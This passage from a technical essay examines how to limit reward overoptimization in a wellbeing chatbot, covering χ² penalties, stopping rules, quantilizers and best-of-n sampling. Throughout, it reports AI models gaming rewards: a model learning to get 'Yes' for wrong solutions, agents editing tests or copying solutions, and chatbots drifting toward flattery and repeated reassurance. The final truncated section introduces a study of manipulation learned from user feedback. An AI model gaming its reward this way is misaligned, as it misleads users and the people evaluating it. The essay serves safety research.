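The χ² penalty is harder to implement. Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained an extra network to estimate the ratios between them. Exponentiating its output made training unstable, so they clipped the penalty term and dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². An exploit that the policy uses less than 1% of the time could therefore disappear from the estimate. The chatbot runs avoided this problem because a language model's reply probabilities are known exactly. Those runs also penalized χ² itself instead of its square root.

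The other drawback is that the χ² penalty also blocks good replies that are rare. In a comment on the forum post, one of its authors wrote that χ² works where KL fails, but that it will probably help only when the reference model is already capable. Suppose the reference model asks a despairing user directly about suicidal thoughts once in 10,000 such conversations, and a good counselor would do so half the time. Matching the counselor would produce a KL divergence of 3.9 nats but a χ² divergence of about 2,500. To make that change without so large a penalty, the team would first have to build a reference model that asks more often, for example by training it on counselors' conversations.

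## Deciding when to stop training

A team can also limit optimization by ending training while the wellbeing reward is still rising. In Gao's experiments, stopping early had about the same effect on quality as a KL penalty. Choosing when to stop is hard because the score in the training log keeps improving. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs only the score and a bound on how wrong the score can be. Nobody can yet apply the rule to a chatbot as written, but the geometry behind it explains why true quality often rises and then falls.

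### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Suppose the chatbot has a third possible reply to the woman with the silent sister, a curt suggestion that she ask somebody else. The numbers are made up:

| Reply | Score | True wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A, flattering | 8 | 3 |
| B, questioning | 6 | 7 |
| C, curt | 1 | 2 |

A policy now consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so every policy is a point in a triangle. At each corner the chatbot always gives the same reply, and at the center it gives each reply a third of the time. The average score changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the triangle and rises fastest in one direction. True wellbeing has its own direction of fastest increase. The larger the angle between these directions, the more misleading the score is. At 0° the score ranks all policies correctly, and beyond 90° the quickest way to raise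 the score lowers wellbeing.

Training starts with a policy that gives A, B and C equally often, for an average score of 5 and average wellbeing of 4. The score rises fastest when the policy gives A much more often, B slightly more often and C less often. By the time C reaches zero, the policy gives A 58% of the time and B 42%, and the average score has risen to 7.17 and average wellbeing to 4.67.

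The probability of C can't go below zero, so training has reached an edge of the triangle. The score can now rise only by moving along that edge, replacing B with A. At the corner, the score is 8 and wellbeing is 3, lower than before training. The score overrated A from the beginning, but the gain from dropping C outweighed this error until C was gone. In real training, wellbeing shifts from rising to falling more gradually. If the team gradually loosens a KL penalty in this example, wellbeing also peaks, at about 4.27, and then declines.

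Karwowski and colleagues extend this picture to tasks with many steps by using occupancy measures, the records of situations and actions that Laidlaw and colleagues compared. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. Its corners correspond to policies that always act the same way in the same situation. Training can hit several sides in turn, changing direction each time. The researchers prove that under steepest ascent, the score gained per unit of movement never increases after a turn. Each turn therefore takes training further from the direction in which the score rises fastest, which makes a fall in true reward more likely.

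To find out how often such falls happen, they built small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of situations. In each one they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two to make ten proxies of varying accuracy. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. Proxies further from the true reward caused larger falls and earlier peaks, while the number of situations had no detectable effect. The 19.3% depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't estimate the risk for a wellbeing reward.

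### The stopping rule

The rule tracks how much score training gains for each unit of distance that the policy moves. Training stops at the first step where

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert.$$

Here $J$ is the average score, $\eta$ is the occupancy measure, and $\theta$ is the team's upper bound on the angle between the score and true wellbeing. $\lVert R \rVert$ is the magnitude of the reward, excluding any part that no policy can affect. This magnitude equals the slope at the start, when training can still move straight in the score's direction.

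If training moves at an angle $\varphi$ to the score's direction, the score rises at $\cos\varphi$ times its initial slope. The direction of true wellbeing could lie up to $\theta$ further away, at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ to the movement. The next step might lower wellbeing once $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90°, which is equivalent to $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$.

In the triangle, the slope along the edge is 28% of the initial slope. The true angle between score and wellbeing is 65°, so a team that knew this would stop once the slope fell below 91% of its initial value, which happens at the edge, where wellbeing peaks. A team that believed the angle was at most 10° would use a threshold of 17%, continue along the edge and end at a wellbeing of 3.

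Anyone implementing the rule should follow this inequality, the paper's Corollary 1, because the printed pseudocode appears to reverse it. The pseudocode's loop continues only while the slope is *below* the threshold, so a literal implementation would usually stop before taking a step.

The rule is optimal for a team that knows only that the angle between the score and true wellbeing is at most $\theta$. Every step before the stopping point raises every reward function within $\theta$ of the score, so wellbeing improves whichever of them is the true one. The next step would lower at least one of them, so continuing along the same path is no longer safe for all of them.

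Karwowski and colleagues also claim that the policy at the stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any policy along the path. This is correct when the rule stops at the first edge, but it can fail after the path has turned several times. With four equally common replies that score 3, 1, 0 and −4, and a bound of 20°, training slightly past the stopping point raises the worst case by about 1%. A separate method in the paper finds the policy with the highest worst-case true reward. It rewards movement in the score's direction and subtracts $\tan\theta$ times the movement at right angles to it.

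### What the rule gives up

When the researchers applied the rule to the same environments, true reward didn't fall after a peak in any run. But the rule lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. Losses were smallest in the random networks, where half the runs lost about 0.1% or less. They were largest in a grid where the agent could slip off a cliff, and the middle half of the runs there lost between 12% and 72%. These figures leave out 320 runs in which the calculation failed numerically.

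The losses are large because the rule stops as soon as one possible true reward would fall, even though most of the others would keep rising. In four out of five runs, there was no fall to prevent. If the score in the triangle were exactly right, a team using a bound of 20° would still stop at the edge, with an average of 7.17 instead of 8, and miss 28% of the possible improvement.

The threshold rises quickly with the bound. The last column is an illustration only and treats the correlation between score and true wellbeing as the cosine of $\theta$:

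| Bound θ | Stop when the slope falls below this share of its initial value | Correlation, if it equals cos θ |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 17% | 0.98 |
| 30° | 50% | 0.87 |
| 45° | 71% | 0.71 |
| 72.5° | 95% | 0.30 |

The rule's threshold is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation. The same factor limits the guarantee for the χ² penalty. A correlation of 0.3 would be respectable for a score meant to predict how people feel weeks later, but with that correlation the rule stops training almost at once, at its first noticeable change of direction.

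In the triangle, the correlation and the cosine are both 0.42 because the starting policy gives all three replies equally often. They differ for a real chatbot because the correlation weights each reply by how often the reference model gives it, while the angle weights all replies equally, including very rare ones that training might make common. A high correlation among today's replies therefore doesn't put an upper bound on $\theta$.

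### Why a chatbot team can't use the rule directly

Occupancy measures are an obstacle for chatbots because the number of corners of the polytope grows exponentially with the number of situations, and every possible transcript is a separate situation. Karwowski and colleagues could not compute the exact path even for their small environments, so they approximated it with standard training methods. They suggest estimating occupancy measures from sampled behavior but warn that this may require a lot of computation and be noisy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a related method that trains against the worst-case reward. The method estimates the ratios between occupancy measures with an extra network, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, and errors in the estimates weaken its guarantee.

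A team can compute the probability of any reply, so it might measure distance by KL divergence instead. The result then depends on whether the rule uses the KL divergence or its square root. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so the gain per unit of that square root never falls and the rule would never stop training. The gain per nat of KL divergence does fall, but stopping when it drops below a fixed number of points leads in theory to the same policy as a KL penalty with that number as its coefficient, and the bound on the angle is no longer used.

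The larger obstacle is that nobody knows $\theta$ for a wellbeing reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from how the team built the reward and how much data it used, or directly from an expensive measure of the true reward such as expert judgment. For wellbeing, that measure would be follow-up outcomes. As with the χ² penalty, noise in the follow-up answers only makes the limit more cautious. The danger lies in estimating $\theta$ from the reference model's replies. In all the environments Laidlaw and colleagues tested, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the starting policy, but the correlation broke down once training optimized the proxy.

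A commenter on a forum post about *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* raised a related objection, that Goodhart's law concerns cases where a proxy stops tracking the goal altogether in some situations, and a bound on the angle assumes such cases away. The theorem still holds, because a complete breakdown in some situations would only make the true angle larger. But a team that had never observed those situations would set the bound too low, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that the result could then be as bad as training with no limit. A bound that is too high only sacrifices some improvement.

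They also describe a way to reduce this drawback. Each time training reaches the stopping point, the team gets better information about the true reward, which gives it a more accurate score and a smaller $\theta$, and then continues training. They prove that this procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward if the information can be made as accurate as necessary.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations of a similar cycle for language models, with a new reward model in every round. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three. The simulations treated a gold reward model's scores as the truth, and follow-up answers are scarcer and much noisier than those scores.

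### Stopping on follow-up outcomes

In practice, a team can instead measure true wellbeing during training and stop when it no longer improves. This drops the worst-case reasoning and does not require $\theta$. The team picks a follow-up outcome that training never uses, checks it at intervals, and keeps the model version with the best result.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a simple rule that ends a training run after two consecutive falls in a held-out quality score and keeps the best saved version. The paper tests the rule on simulated training curves, 60% of which peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, while the rest kept improving. With checks every 15% of the run, the rule caught 99% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the improving ones.

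Alternatives that ignored the quality score did much worse. Stopping every run at a fixed point cut short 64.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss leveled off missed more than 60% of the declining runs, since the loss leveled off in healthy runs too. The researchers say the main test still missing is a replay on real training records.

The accuracy of a rule like this depends heavily on noise. The simulated declines ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 on the quality scale. When the noise in each check had a standard deviation of 0.05, about a quarter of a typical decline, the rule caught 89% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 7% of the healthy ones. To keep noise at a quarter of the decline for a fall of 0.06 standard deviations, as in the Kirk trial, each check would need about 4,400 answers. At a 39% response rate, six checks would require recruiting about 68,000 people.

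With fewer people, the rule responds mostly to chance. If quality doesn't change and the errors in the checks are independent, any three successive results have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order, and a run with six checks has about a 52% chance of two consecutive falls somewhere. Stopping on a plateau does little harm, but the rule would stop training nearly as often when noise hides a slow improvement.

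Pausing a run at each of six checks for a three-week follow-up would also add more than four months. It is quicker to train once without pausing, save a version at every interval, and randomly assign users among all the versions at the same time. The team then selects a saved version, and the only waste is the computing time spent training past the best one.

For best-of-n sampling, a team can choose n without collecting new conversations. HedgeTune, a method by Khalaf and colleagues, needs only one set of the reference model's replies, each with a proxy score and a true score. It converts each reply's proxy score to a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. Best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of a reply at percentile $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$, so weighting the true scores by this factor estimates the average true score for any n. HedgeTune then solves for the n that maximizes this average. A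 softer version of best-of-n picks among the n replies at random, with higher odds for higher proxy scores. Its average true score peaks where the proxy percentile and the true score stop being correlated among the selected replies.

A team could use follow-up outcomes as the true scores if it scores and selects whole conversations, because a follow-up answer can't be traced to one reply. The effective number of answers falls quickly as n grows, since a few high-scoring conversations receive most of the weight. It is $(2n-1)/n^2$ times the actual number, so 10,000 follow-ups are equivalent to about 310 at n = 64 and 78 at n = 256. Reinforcement learning changes the replies themselves, so this method doesn't work for a policy whose replies the reference model would almost never give.

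### Warning signs that arrive sooner

Because outcomes arrive late, some researchers look for a faster signal that training has gone too far. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports experiments with Llama 2 7B in which a detector of reward gaming decided when to stop. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to those from ordinary training and from training with a KL penalty. The paper's explanation is that the penalty restricts which policies training can reach. Like Ackermann's experiments, these compared finished models, so they need not conflict with Gao's finding. GPT-4's preferences are also only another proxy for wellbeing.

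A stopping step taken from one earlier run could come well after the peak in the next, because gaming may start at a different point. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs on coding problems with flaws that a model could exploit. It defined the onset of gaming as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploited a flaw. Onset varied between repeated runs with identical settings, and a model that gamed more often before training didn't necessarily reach it sooner. Predictions of the median onset of five runs, based on five others with the same settings, were off by 24% on average.

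Their simulator models how training rewards change the frequency of correct, gaming and other attempts at each problem. Fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset of gaming in a 4-billion-parameter model to within 11.3%. The team also used it to find an order of training problems that delayed gaming by 96.6%. These results depend on programs that recognize each exploit in the code. Nobody has a comparably reliable detector for flattery, and gaming may begin before or after users start to do worse.

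### How repeated checks turn the outcome into a target

Every time a team uses the follow-up outcome to choose a version, it optimizes that outcome a little. Choosing the best of several saved versions is best-of-n sampling applied to whole policies. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the version with the best follow-up result is likely to owe some of that result to luck.

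With 4,400 answers per version, chance alone moves each average by about 0.015 standard deviations. If six versions are equally good, the one with the highest average will look about 0.019 standard deviations better than it is. If the team also tries ten settings for the reward weights and keeps the best of all 60 versions, the error grows to about 0.035. That is more than half of the largest difference in the Kirk trial, and it would appear in a report as a real benefit.

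Larger samples shrink this error but don't correct flaws in the outcome measure. Some versions may raise questionnaire scores without helping anyone, for example by discouraging dissatisfied users from returning the questionnaire or by encouraging people to describe themselves as coping well. Repeatedly selecting versions by their scores favors these versions, even though the training algorithm never receives the answers.

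Using some true outcomes in training can still be worthwhile. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a run in which a language model learned to solve reasoning problems, with rewards based on an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Training continued far past the point where accuracy leveled off, and accuracy then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get a "Yes" for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to as few as 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. A wellbeing reward would probably need a much larger share of true outcomes, because a single follow-up answer is mostly noise, whereas the correct answer to a reasoning problem is certain. Any outcome used in training also stops being an independent check.

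A team should therefore divide its users before training starts. One group's follow-ups can guide when to stop, with the number of checks fixed in advance. Another group should play no part in any decision until the team has settled on a version, and its questionnaire should differ from the first group's. If the team dislikes the final result and resumes training, it needs a new group for the next final test, because the old group's answers have now influenced the policy too.

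## Sampling from the best fraction of replies

A quantilizer limits how much more common any single reply can become, whereas KL penalties and early stopping limit how far a policy moves on average. A team can use a quantilizer without training the chatbot. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety.

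MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, describes quantilization as a precise form of "satisficing", or settling for a good enough option. A rule that accepts any option above some threshold permits the most extreme one available. Taylor's rule instead picks at random from the good options, and ordinary options come up more often than strange ones.

### The procedure and its guarantee

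For a chatbot, the procedure has three steps:

1. Draw $N$ replies to the conversation from the reference model.
2. Rank them by the wellbeing reward.
3. Keep the best $qN$ and send the user one of them at random.

With $N = 100$ and $q = 0.1$, the user gets one of the ten best replies. As $N$ grows, the procedure approaches the exact quantilizer,

$$\pi_q(y \mid x) = \begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)/q & \text{if } y \text{ is in the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

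A reply that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability. At $q = 1$ the quantilizer is the reference model, and as $q$ approaches zero it always gives the highest-scoring reply that the reference model can produce.

No reply becomes more than $1/q$ times likelier. Among $N$ draws, a reply $y$ turns up $N\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ times on average, and the last step picks each draw with a probability of at most $1/(qN)$. Multiplying the two gives at most $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)/q$, whatever the value of $N$. Now let $h(y) \ge 0$ be the harm that a reply does. Then

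$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[h] = \sum_y \pi_q(y \mid x)\,h(y) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,h(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[h].$$

The guarantee holds even if the score is too high for every harmful reply or has heavy-tailed error. At $q = 0.1$, a reply that the reference model gives once in a trillion times appears at most once in 100 billion. The cap also applies to each conversation separately, whereas a policy under an average KL limit can concentrate its changes on the few emotional conversations.

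Sampling from the top fraction $q$ of replies gives the highest average score possible without making any reply more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the original policy. To maximize the score within this cap, a policy should give the best reply as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on. It will have assigned all its probability exactly when it has filled the top fraction $q$.

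The cap is also necessary for the harm guarantee. If a policy made one reply more than $1/q$ times likelier than the reference model does, and only that reply were harmful, expected harm would exceed $1/q$ times the reference model's. A team that wants the guarantee without knowing which replies are harmful therefore can't do better than a quantilizer.

### What the guarantee assumes about harm

The guarantee is useful only if the reference model rarely does harm. If the reference model flatters at least a tenth of the time and flattering replies score higher, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ can flatter every time.

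The proof also requires $h$ to count harm alone, without subtracting any good that other replies do. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what happens otherwise. Suppose the reference model's replies are on average at most $k$ points worse than their scores suggest, and no reply is more than $c$ points better than its score. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[\text{true wellbeing}] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[\text{score}] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{(1-q)\,c}{q}.$$

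With $c = 0$, only the loss of $k/q$ remains. With $c = 1$ and $q = 0.1$, the last term alone is 9 points. This worst case occurs, for example, if 90% of replies are 1 point better than their scores, the other 10% are 9 points worse, and the quantilizer selects only from that 10%. The errors still average zero under the reference model.

So a team has to establish the guarantee by looking for harmful replies directly, not by checking that the reference model's users do well on average. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen replies and find no harmful ones, the team can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. This covers only harm that a reviewer can recognize in a transcript, so it misses much of what happens between the user and her sister afterwards.

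Carey also shows when other strategies have better guarantees. If hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefit doesn't, a team should either copy the reference model or maximize the score. If neither has a limit, copying the reference model is the only strategy with any guarantee.

### Choosing the fraction

Suppose 0.1% of the reference model's replies are harmful, and all of them score well. Suppose also that scores and true wellbeing follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.3, leaving aside the harmful replies. The gains below are in standard deviations of the reference model's replies:

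| Fraction q | Harmful replies, at most | Gain in score | Gain in true wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.75 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.67 | 0.80 |

The gain in wellbeing is the gain in score times the correlation between score and wellbeing. As $q$ shrinks, the worst-case rate of harmful replies grows in proportion to $1/q$, while the gain in wellbeing grows much more slowly. Lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 0.27 standard deviations of wellbeing and up to 9 percentage points of harmful replies. In the worst case, this is worthwhile only if a harmful reply does less damage than losing about 3 standard deviations of wellbeing.

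A team can use the same calculation to choose $q$. If a harmful reply does 1 standard deviation of harm, the gain minus the worst-case harm is largest near $q = 0.01$. If it does 14 standard deviations of harm, the best $q$ is about 0.1. A reply that worsens a crisis could easily do more harm than that, so a team might set a larger $q$ for emotional conversations than for routine ones.

### Comparison with best-of-n and a KL budget

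Best-of-n sampling has a cap too. Replies drawn $n$ times can't become more than $n$ times likelier, so best-of-10 has the same cap as a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$. In KL divergence they differ. Every reply that a quantilizer can give has exactly $1/q$ times its old probability, so the divergence is exactly $\ln(1/q)$ nats. Best-of-n spreads its preference more gradually and uses fewer nats. For bell-curve scores, the methods compare as follows:

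| Method | Largest increase in a reply's probability | KL divergence in nats | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 times | 2.30 | 1.75 |
| Best of 10 | 10 times | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| Best of 26 | 26 times | 2.30 | 1.98 |
| Best policy with a KL budget of 2.30 | no limit | 2.30 | 2.15 |

Each method gets the highest score possible for a given limit on the quantity it restricts. At the same KL divergence, the policy with a KL budget scores higher than the quantilizer, but it makes a reply with a one-in-a-million score about 2,700 times as likely as it was before optimization. A budget of 2.30 nats would also allow a policy to give the harmful 0.1% of replies up to about 43% of the time, compared with at most 1% for the quantilizer.

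The quantilizer raises the score more than best-of-10 does, but it requires more computation. Keeping the best ten of 100 draws raises the score by about 1.73 standard deviations, close to the exact quantilizer, but the chatbot has to write 100 replies for each one it sends. Best-of-10 raises the score by 1.54 standard deviations and requires only ten replies.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out a practical advantage of best-of-n sampling over reinforcement learning that also applies to quantilizers. The reference model writes every reply the user receives, so selection can find a rare exploit only if it appears among the draws. Reinforcement learning can make the exploit a little more common with each update until it is frequent.

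### How the cap grows over a conversation

MIRI notes Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which is relevant to a companion chatbot because it replies many times. If the chatbot quantilizes each turn with $q = 0.5$, each reply can become at most twice as likely. Over 20 turns, a particular sequence of replies can become $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely.

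Suppose the user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals gets it from the reference model in half of its turns, at random, and the score favors reassurance. The reference model reassures her 20 times in a row in about one conversation in a million. The quantilizer does so in every conversation, even though at every turn it samples only from the higher-scoring half of the reference model's replies.

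How much this matters depends on how the harm arises. If each reassurance did the same amount of harm regardless of earlier ones, the total harm would only double. If a few reassurances are harmless and the damage comes from never hearing anything else, the per-turn guarantee doesn't help. Companionship is a bad case because dependence and avoidance develop over many turns.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* is evidence on the other side.

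That 2026 paper applied best-of-n to every action of AI agents working on computer tasks, then used an AI judge to look for cheating in the 2,300 attempts that passed. The judge flagged 17, and no setting differed significantly from its baseline. But the judge checked for acts that are wrong by themselves, such as editing the tests or copying the published solution, and a string of individually reasonable reassurances contains no such act.

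To keep the cap at 10 for a whole conversation, the team has to rank complete conversations and pick at random from the best tenth. The conversation with 20 reassurances then occurs at most about once in 100,000 conversations. This is difficult because a real user can't have the same conversation 100 times so that the team can keep one. A simulated user could, but the chatbot would have to generate 2,000 replies for each 20-turn conversation selected, and a real user will soon write something that the simulated one did not.

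The team could instead divide the cap among the turns. Setting $q = 0.89$ at each of 20 turns gives a total cap of about 10, and each turn drops only the worst 11% of replies. If the turns' scores are independent and add up, the whole conversation's score rises by 0.94 standard deviations, about half the 1.75 gained by selecting among whole conversations. A cap that covers months of conversations would leave almost no gain.

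For harm that builds up over months, the choice should be among complete policies. A team could train 100 variants, rank them by how their users fare and deploy one of the best ten at random. Expected harm over the whole period would be at most ten times that of an average variant. But at 4,400 follow-up answers per variant, the ranking alone would take 440,000 answers. *Quantilization*, a wiki entry on GreaterWrong, calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. That is fair for long relationships but too harsh for single replies, where the procedure takes only a few lines of code.

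### Experiments with quantilized demonstrations

Carey tested a less compute-intensive way to choose among whole sequences in a paper for the 2019 SafeML workshop. He collected recordings of people playing three simulated games, taking those of Video Pinball from an existing dataset. He ranked the complete games by a flawed score and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction. He compared this network with one that imitated all the games and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the flawed score.

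| Game | Human games recorded | Flawed score | What the maximizing agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | 901 | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | about 3,800 | How far the robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game, with no deduction for a trick the designer dislikes | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

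The quantilizers got better true scores than the maximizing agents in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also substantially beat plain imitation, but larger fractions gave little improvement. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore holds in all three games only for the comparison with the maximizing agents.

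The theoretical guarantee applies to Video Pinball, where the hidden part of the true score can only be a deduction, so that game should have been the most favorable case. Carey points out that his networks only approximate a quantilizer and had only samples from the human players' distribution. Small samples probably contributed too, since the best 1% of 380 games is about four. In Hopper, people who leaned forward more also tended to play better, so selecting by the flawed score also selected good games.

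To apply the same approach to a chatbot, a team would record conversations with consenting users, keep those with the best scores and fine-tune the model on them. Many of the best-scoring conversations will be with users who were already doing well, and a chatbot can't reproduce its users' half of the conversation. The team would therefore have to rank conversations against others that started similarly, and the exact cap would no longer hold.

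Fine-tuning a model on the best replies may also improve it only slightly. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) trains a model to imitate best-of-n sampling, to avoid drawing $n$ replies for every message. Training only on the winning replies used data inefficiently and barely improved on the reference model, so the paper also uses pairs of the best and worst replies.

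### Softer versions of best-of-n

Recent work on language models has mostly softened best-of-n instead of using Taylor's rule. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced the score-weighted random choice among $n$ replies that HedgeTune can also tune. As Khalaf and colleagues write it, reply $i$ with score $r_i$ gets probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}}.$$

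At $\lambda = 0$ this is the reference model, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches best-of-n. The earlier paper defines $\lambda$ the other way round, so a small value there means strong selection. The cap of $n$ holds for every $\lambda$, because the reference model has to draw a reply before the chatbot can send it.

With $\lambda$ fixed, soft best-of-n converges to the ideal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1/\lambda$ as $n$ increases. That policy has no fixed cap if scores have no upper limit. Drawing more replies to improve the approximation therefore weakens the guarantee, whereas a quantilizer's cap stays at $1/q$ regardless of the number drawn.

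Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws one reply plus a Poisson-distributed number of others, with mean $\mu$, and sends the highest-scoring one. When scores are converted to percentiles, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average percentile. A team could use it to try many strengths of KL penalty without training a policy for each.

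Their experiments show when softening helps. In a simulation with 60,000 replies to one prompt, they made the proxy exactly right except among the highest-scoring replies, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when only the top 5% were affected, a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from $n \approx 50$ onward. With proxies trained on a gold model's preferences, a tuned $\lambda$ reached the peak without the later decline. When a proxy always disagreed with the gold model, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$.

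Adding noise to the choice has a similar effect. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyzes a noisy form of best-of-n, developed to protect the privacy of people who supplied preference data. A best-of-n reply scores at least as well as a fresh draw from the reference model $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 91% for $n = 10$. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, the average error in the chosen reply grows without limit as $n$ rises without noise. With noise of scale $\sigma$, it levels off at $\sigma_r^2/\sigma$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the errors. The gain in score under a KL penalty, $s^2/\beta$, has the same form, with $\beta$ in place of $\sigma$.

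*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same problem in robot control, where selecting among more candidates increasingly favored those with overoptimistic scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) corrects the scores by subtracting a penalty that is small for replies typical of the model and large for unusual ones. This would suppress strange replies, but flattery is typical of many chatbots and would receive only a small penalty.

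### Objections to quantilization

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes how to set $q$. A team estimates the average error of the score over the trusted distribution and divides it by the largest overestimate the team can accept. For example, an average error of 0.05 points and an acceptable overestimate of 0.5 points give $q = 0.1$.

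Their main worry is that people will be tempted to keep lowering $q$. Each reduction seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the earlier example, going from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the score by nearly one standard deviation, which the whole team can see on a dashboard. The dashboard doesn't show that the worst-case rate of harmful replies rises from 1% to 10%. A team can reduce the temptation by choosing $q$ based on its estimate of harm, before anyone looks at scores. The same objection applies to $n$ in best-of-n, which a team can fix in advance in the same way because $n$ also limits the worst case. The objection applies more strongly to the penalty weight $\beta$, which has no such simple relation to the worst case.

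Demski and Garrabrant also ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. For chatbots, the reference model is an obvious candidate, but its availability doesn't make it trustworthy. They add that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. This matters little for a chatbot whose developers run the sampling code outside the model. A related objection is that a satisficing agent might build a maximizer. MIRI responds that a quantilizer will rarely do so if that step is very unlikely under the reference distribution.

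Critics also argue that a quantilizer is just an optimizer with a short output. If $q = 2^{-b}$, about one random strategy in $2^b$ is in the top fraction, so an optimizer needs only about $b$ bits to name one from an agreed random list. Conversely, if the reference distribution favors strategies with short descriptions, any strategy that takes $b$ bits to describe has a probability of at least roughly $2^{-b}$, so a quantilizer with about that $q$ does at least as well. They conclude that quantilization adds nothing to the old idea of restricting an AI system's output, which many safety researchers already considered inadequate.

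The optimizer and the quantilizer are equivalent in how high they can score, but not in how much harm they may do. An optimizer that always names one strategy will do harm every time if that strategy is harmful, while a quantilizer spreads its choice over the whole top fraction. The comparison is still useful for thinking about chatbots. A fraction of 0.1 amounts to 3.3 bits of choice, which is little when the alternatives are ordinary replies from a decent reference model, but quantilizing each of 20 turns at $q = 0.5$ amounts to 20 bits.

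A quantilizer keeps the very highest-scoring replies, even though they may seem the most suspicious. If the team knows only that harm is rare under the reference model, it has no reason to think the top 1% of replies is worse than the next 9%, and dropping the top 1% only lowers the score. If the team has evidence that errors grow quickly toward the top, as in Khalaf's simulation, it can be better to discard the very top replies as well as the low-scoring ones.

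Carey points out in a short forum comment that a language model that continues a prompt with human-like text is already a quantilizer, because it samples from the small share of human text that begins with that prompt. Its effective $q$ is the probability that a person would write the prompt. This probability is tiny, so using human writing in general as the reference distribution gives only a very weak guarantee. A team that gives its chatbot long instructions to act as a wise counselor should therefore measure the rate of harmful replies with those instructions in place and apply the $1/q$ cap to that rate.

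## Testing whether the limited model still games the reward

Penalties, stopping points and quantiles all depend on estimates. A team won't see a wrong estimate in its training score, so it has to test the finished chatbot. Two cases show what to look for: an experiment with simulated users, and a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days of releasing it.

### Training on the ratings of simulated users

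Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained open model, to please simulated users. A second language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current policy, labeled the best-rated sixteenth "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs down", and trained the policy on both groups. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which is related to DPO but learns from single replies marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

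| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
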